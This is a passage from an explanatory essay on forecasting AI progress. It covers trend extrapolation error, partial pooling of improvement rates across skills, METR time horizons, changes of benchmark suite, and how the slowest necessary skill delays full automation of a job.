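In this formula, h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. A typical error ten years ahead is five times as large as one a year ahead with five years of history, and about four times as large with 16 years.

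Actual squared errors grew with the forecast period roughly as this formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match these errors by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The results support extending a trend, with wide margins. Solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year, and the method gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Technologies whose costs fall faster need wider margins. Of the 66 technologies, DNA sequencing had the fastest fall in cost and the largest yearly fluctuations.

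There are two reasons to expect forecasts to be less accurate for AI. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies using the complete records, including the years they then forecast. This removed cases such as nuclear power, whose cost rose, and probably made trends look more dependable. They also studied production costs, which have natural units, unlike many measures of AI ability.

Forecasting from effort instead of time, as Foster's theory would suggest, may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with a rule in which costs fall as total production grows. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

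*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also finds that extrapolation has done reasonably well in neighbouring areas, and cites Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so using it as the example favours extrapolation.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between one rate for everything and a separate rate for each modality. Partial pooling starts with each modality's own measured rate and moves it towards the average of the group. It moves further when the modality's own record is short or noisy:

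estimate = w × own rate + (1 - w) × group average, where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates across modalities, and e is the standard error of the modality's measured rate. If e is tiny, w is close to 1 and the forecaster relies on the modality's own record. If the modalities hardly differ, w is close to 0 and the forecast is nearly the same as the single-curve forecast.

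Suppose the skills in a group improve by three doublings a year on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of one. A new record shows one skill improving by only one doubling a year. How much weight that estimate deserves depends on its standard error. The last column shows how long the skill would take to close the hundredfold gap described earlier.

| Standard error of the skill's own rate | Weight on its own record | Estimated doublings a year | Time to catch up |
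|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 1.1 | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 20% | 2.6 | 2.6 years |

A separate fit would give 6.6 years in every row, and a pooled trend would give 2.2 years.

If we know the group average well, the expected squared error in this simple model is e² for separate fits, s² for a pooled trend, and s²e² / (s² + e²) for partial pooling, which is always smaller than the other two. The advantage is largest when s and e are similar, where partial pooling roughly halves the squared error. Partial pooling is therefore most useful when the rates differ but each record is too short to show by how much. That describes AI well, since video has less than two years of ratings on one scale and the tests for computer use have changed several times.

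Farmer and Lafond made a cruder compromise of this sort. They gave each technology its own trend and noise level, but used a single number for how far shocks carry over from one year to the next, because estimates for individual technologies were too erratic to use. They thought the true values probably differed, but accepted some bias to avoid a much larger random error.

Partial pooling can mislead when a modality doesn't belong to the group. If every other member is a kind of software work, the method will pull the estimated rate for self-driving cars too high. The spread between the modalities' rates, s, is also hard to estimate from only five or six modalities. A forecaster could partially pool the domains for which METR has time horizons today, but couldn't add images, because they are scored in arena points, which can't be averaged with doublings of a time horizon.

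A better estimate of each rate doesn't settle the question about the five abilities either, because two modalities can improve at the same average rate but have unrelated setbacks, or improve at different rates but be slowed by the same chip shortage.

### What current forecasts assume about other skills

METR concludes from its comparison of domains that even where AI can replace people only for seconds or minutes, horizons may grow to days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to an eight-hour working day in that time would take 7.9 doublings, or one every 7.6 months. That is slower than software's recent pace, so the forecast would look cautious under a pooled rate. At Tesla's rate, two minutes would grow to only 16 minutes in five years.

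METR's evidence for the pooled rate is weakest for skills with short horizons, where the forecast depends on it most. The conclusion is a reasonable guess for skills that resemble the ones METR measured, but a much weaker one for other skills.

Forecasts from the Epoch Capabilities Index have a similar limitation. For more than half of the 38 tests behind the original version, at least one leading company had reported results, and Ho and colleagues treat this as a sign that companies optimise for those tests. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, we can predict scores on tests like these. To predict performance on anything else, we have to assume that it rises along with these scores.

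In its study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have made a deliberate effort and a computer can check the answers. A forecaster who fits one trend to the period since 2024 and applies it to every skill would therefore be assuming that the acceleration is general, which nobody has shown.

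A change of test can move a forecast too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven AI systems that METR measured with both its old and new task suites. Each doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with so few systems the figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. If the relation held over a wide range, a hundredfold gap on the old suite would be about a 260-fold gap on the new one. A forecast catch-up date would stay the same only if the forecaster measured both the gap and the rate with the same suite. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is always a claim about a particular version of a measurement.

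### The slowest necessary skill

METR expects the date of automation, whether of AI research or of the wider economy, to depend on the last skills that AI learns. An average rate of progress says little about that date. Suppose a job needs three skills, each at a horizon of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours:

| Skill | How far behind today | Doubling time | Good enough after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Not behind | 4 months | 0 years |
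| Using office software | 100 times | 4 months | 2.2 years |
| Inspecting equipment on site | 10 times | 20 months | 5.5 years |

AI is worst today at using office software, but the on-site inspections hold up the job three years longer. A forecaster who assumed all three skills improve at the same pace would get the date wrong and mistake office software for the obstacle.

The argument applies to replacing a worker completely. A company can benefit much earlier by giving AI the parts of the job it can do. If inspections take 10% of the hours and AI does everything else, one person could cover the inspections for ten jobs. That would change the occupation a great deal, but the person's time would still limit the gain to a factor of ten until AI could do the inspections too.

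Companies can also work around a weak skill by changing how the job is done. They could fit the equipment with sensors so that nobody needs to visit, much as some AI agents write code instead of reading a screen.

The slow rate can also change. Becker notes that AI companies choose which skills to train roughly in order of how much they gain for the money, and could change their focus later. Once AI can do everything else in a job, the missing skill becomes worth far more, so a company has a reason to spend heavily on it. Progress on that skill could speed up quickly if it was slow because nobody had paid for it, but may not if it was slow because of the obstacles behind the separate-curves view, such as scarce data or tests that take weeks in the real world.

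For many occupations, we can't do this calculation. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks it used hardly cover their main skills. Nobody has measured AI's time horizon, or how fast it is growing, for skills like persuading a reluctant colleague or noticing that a patient looks worse than yesterday. If a skill like that turns out to be the slowest, the date of automation depends on a trend we have no data for.
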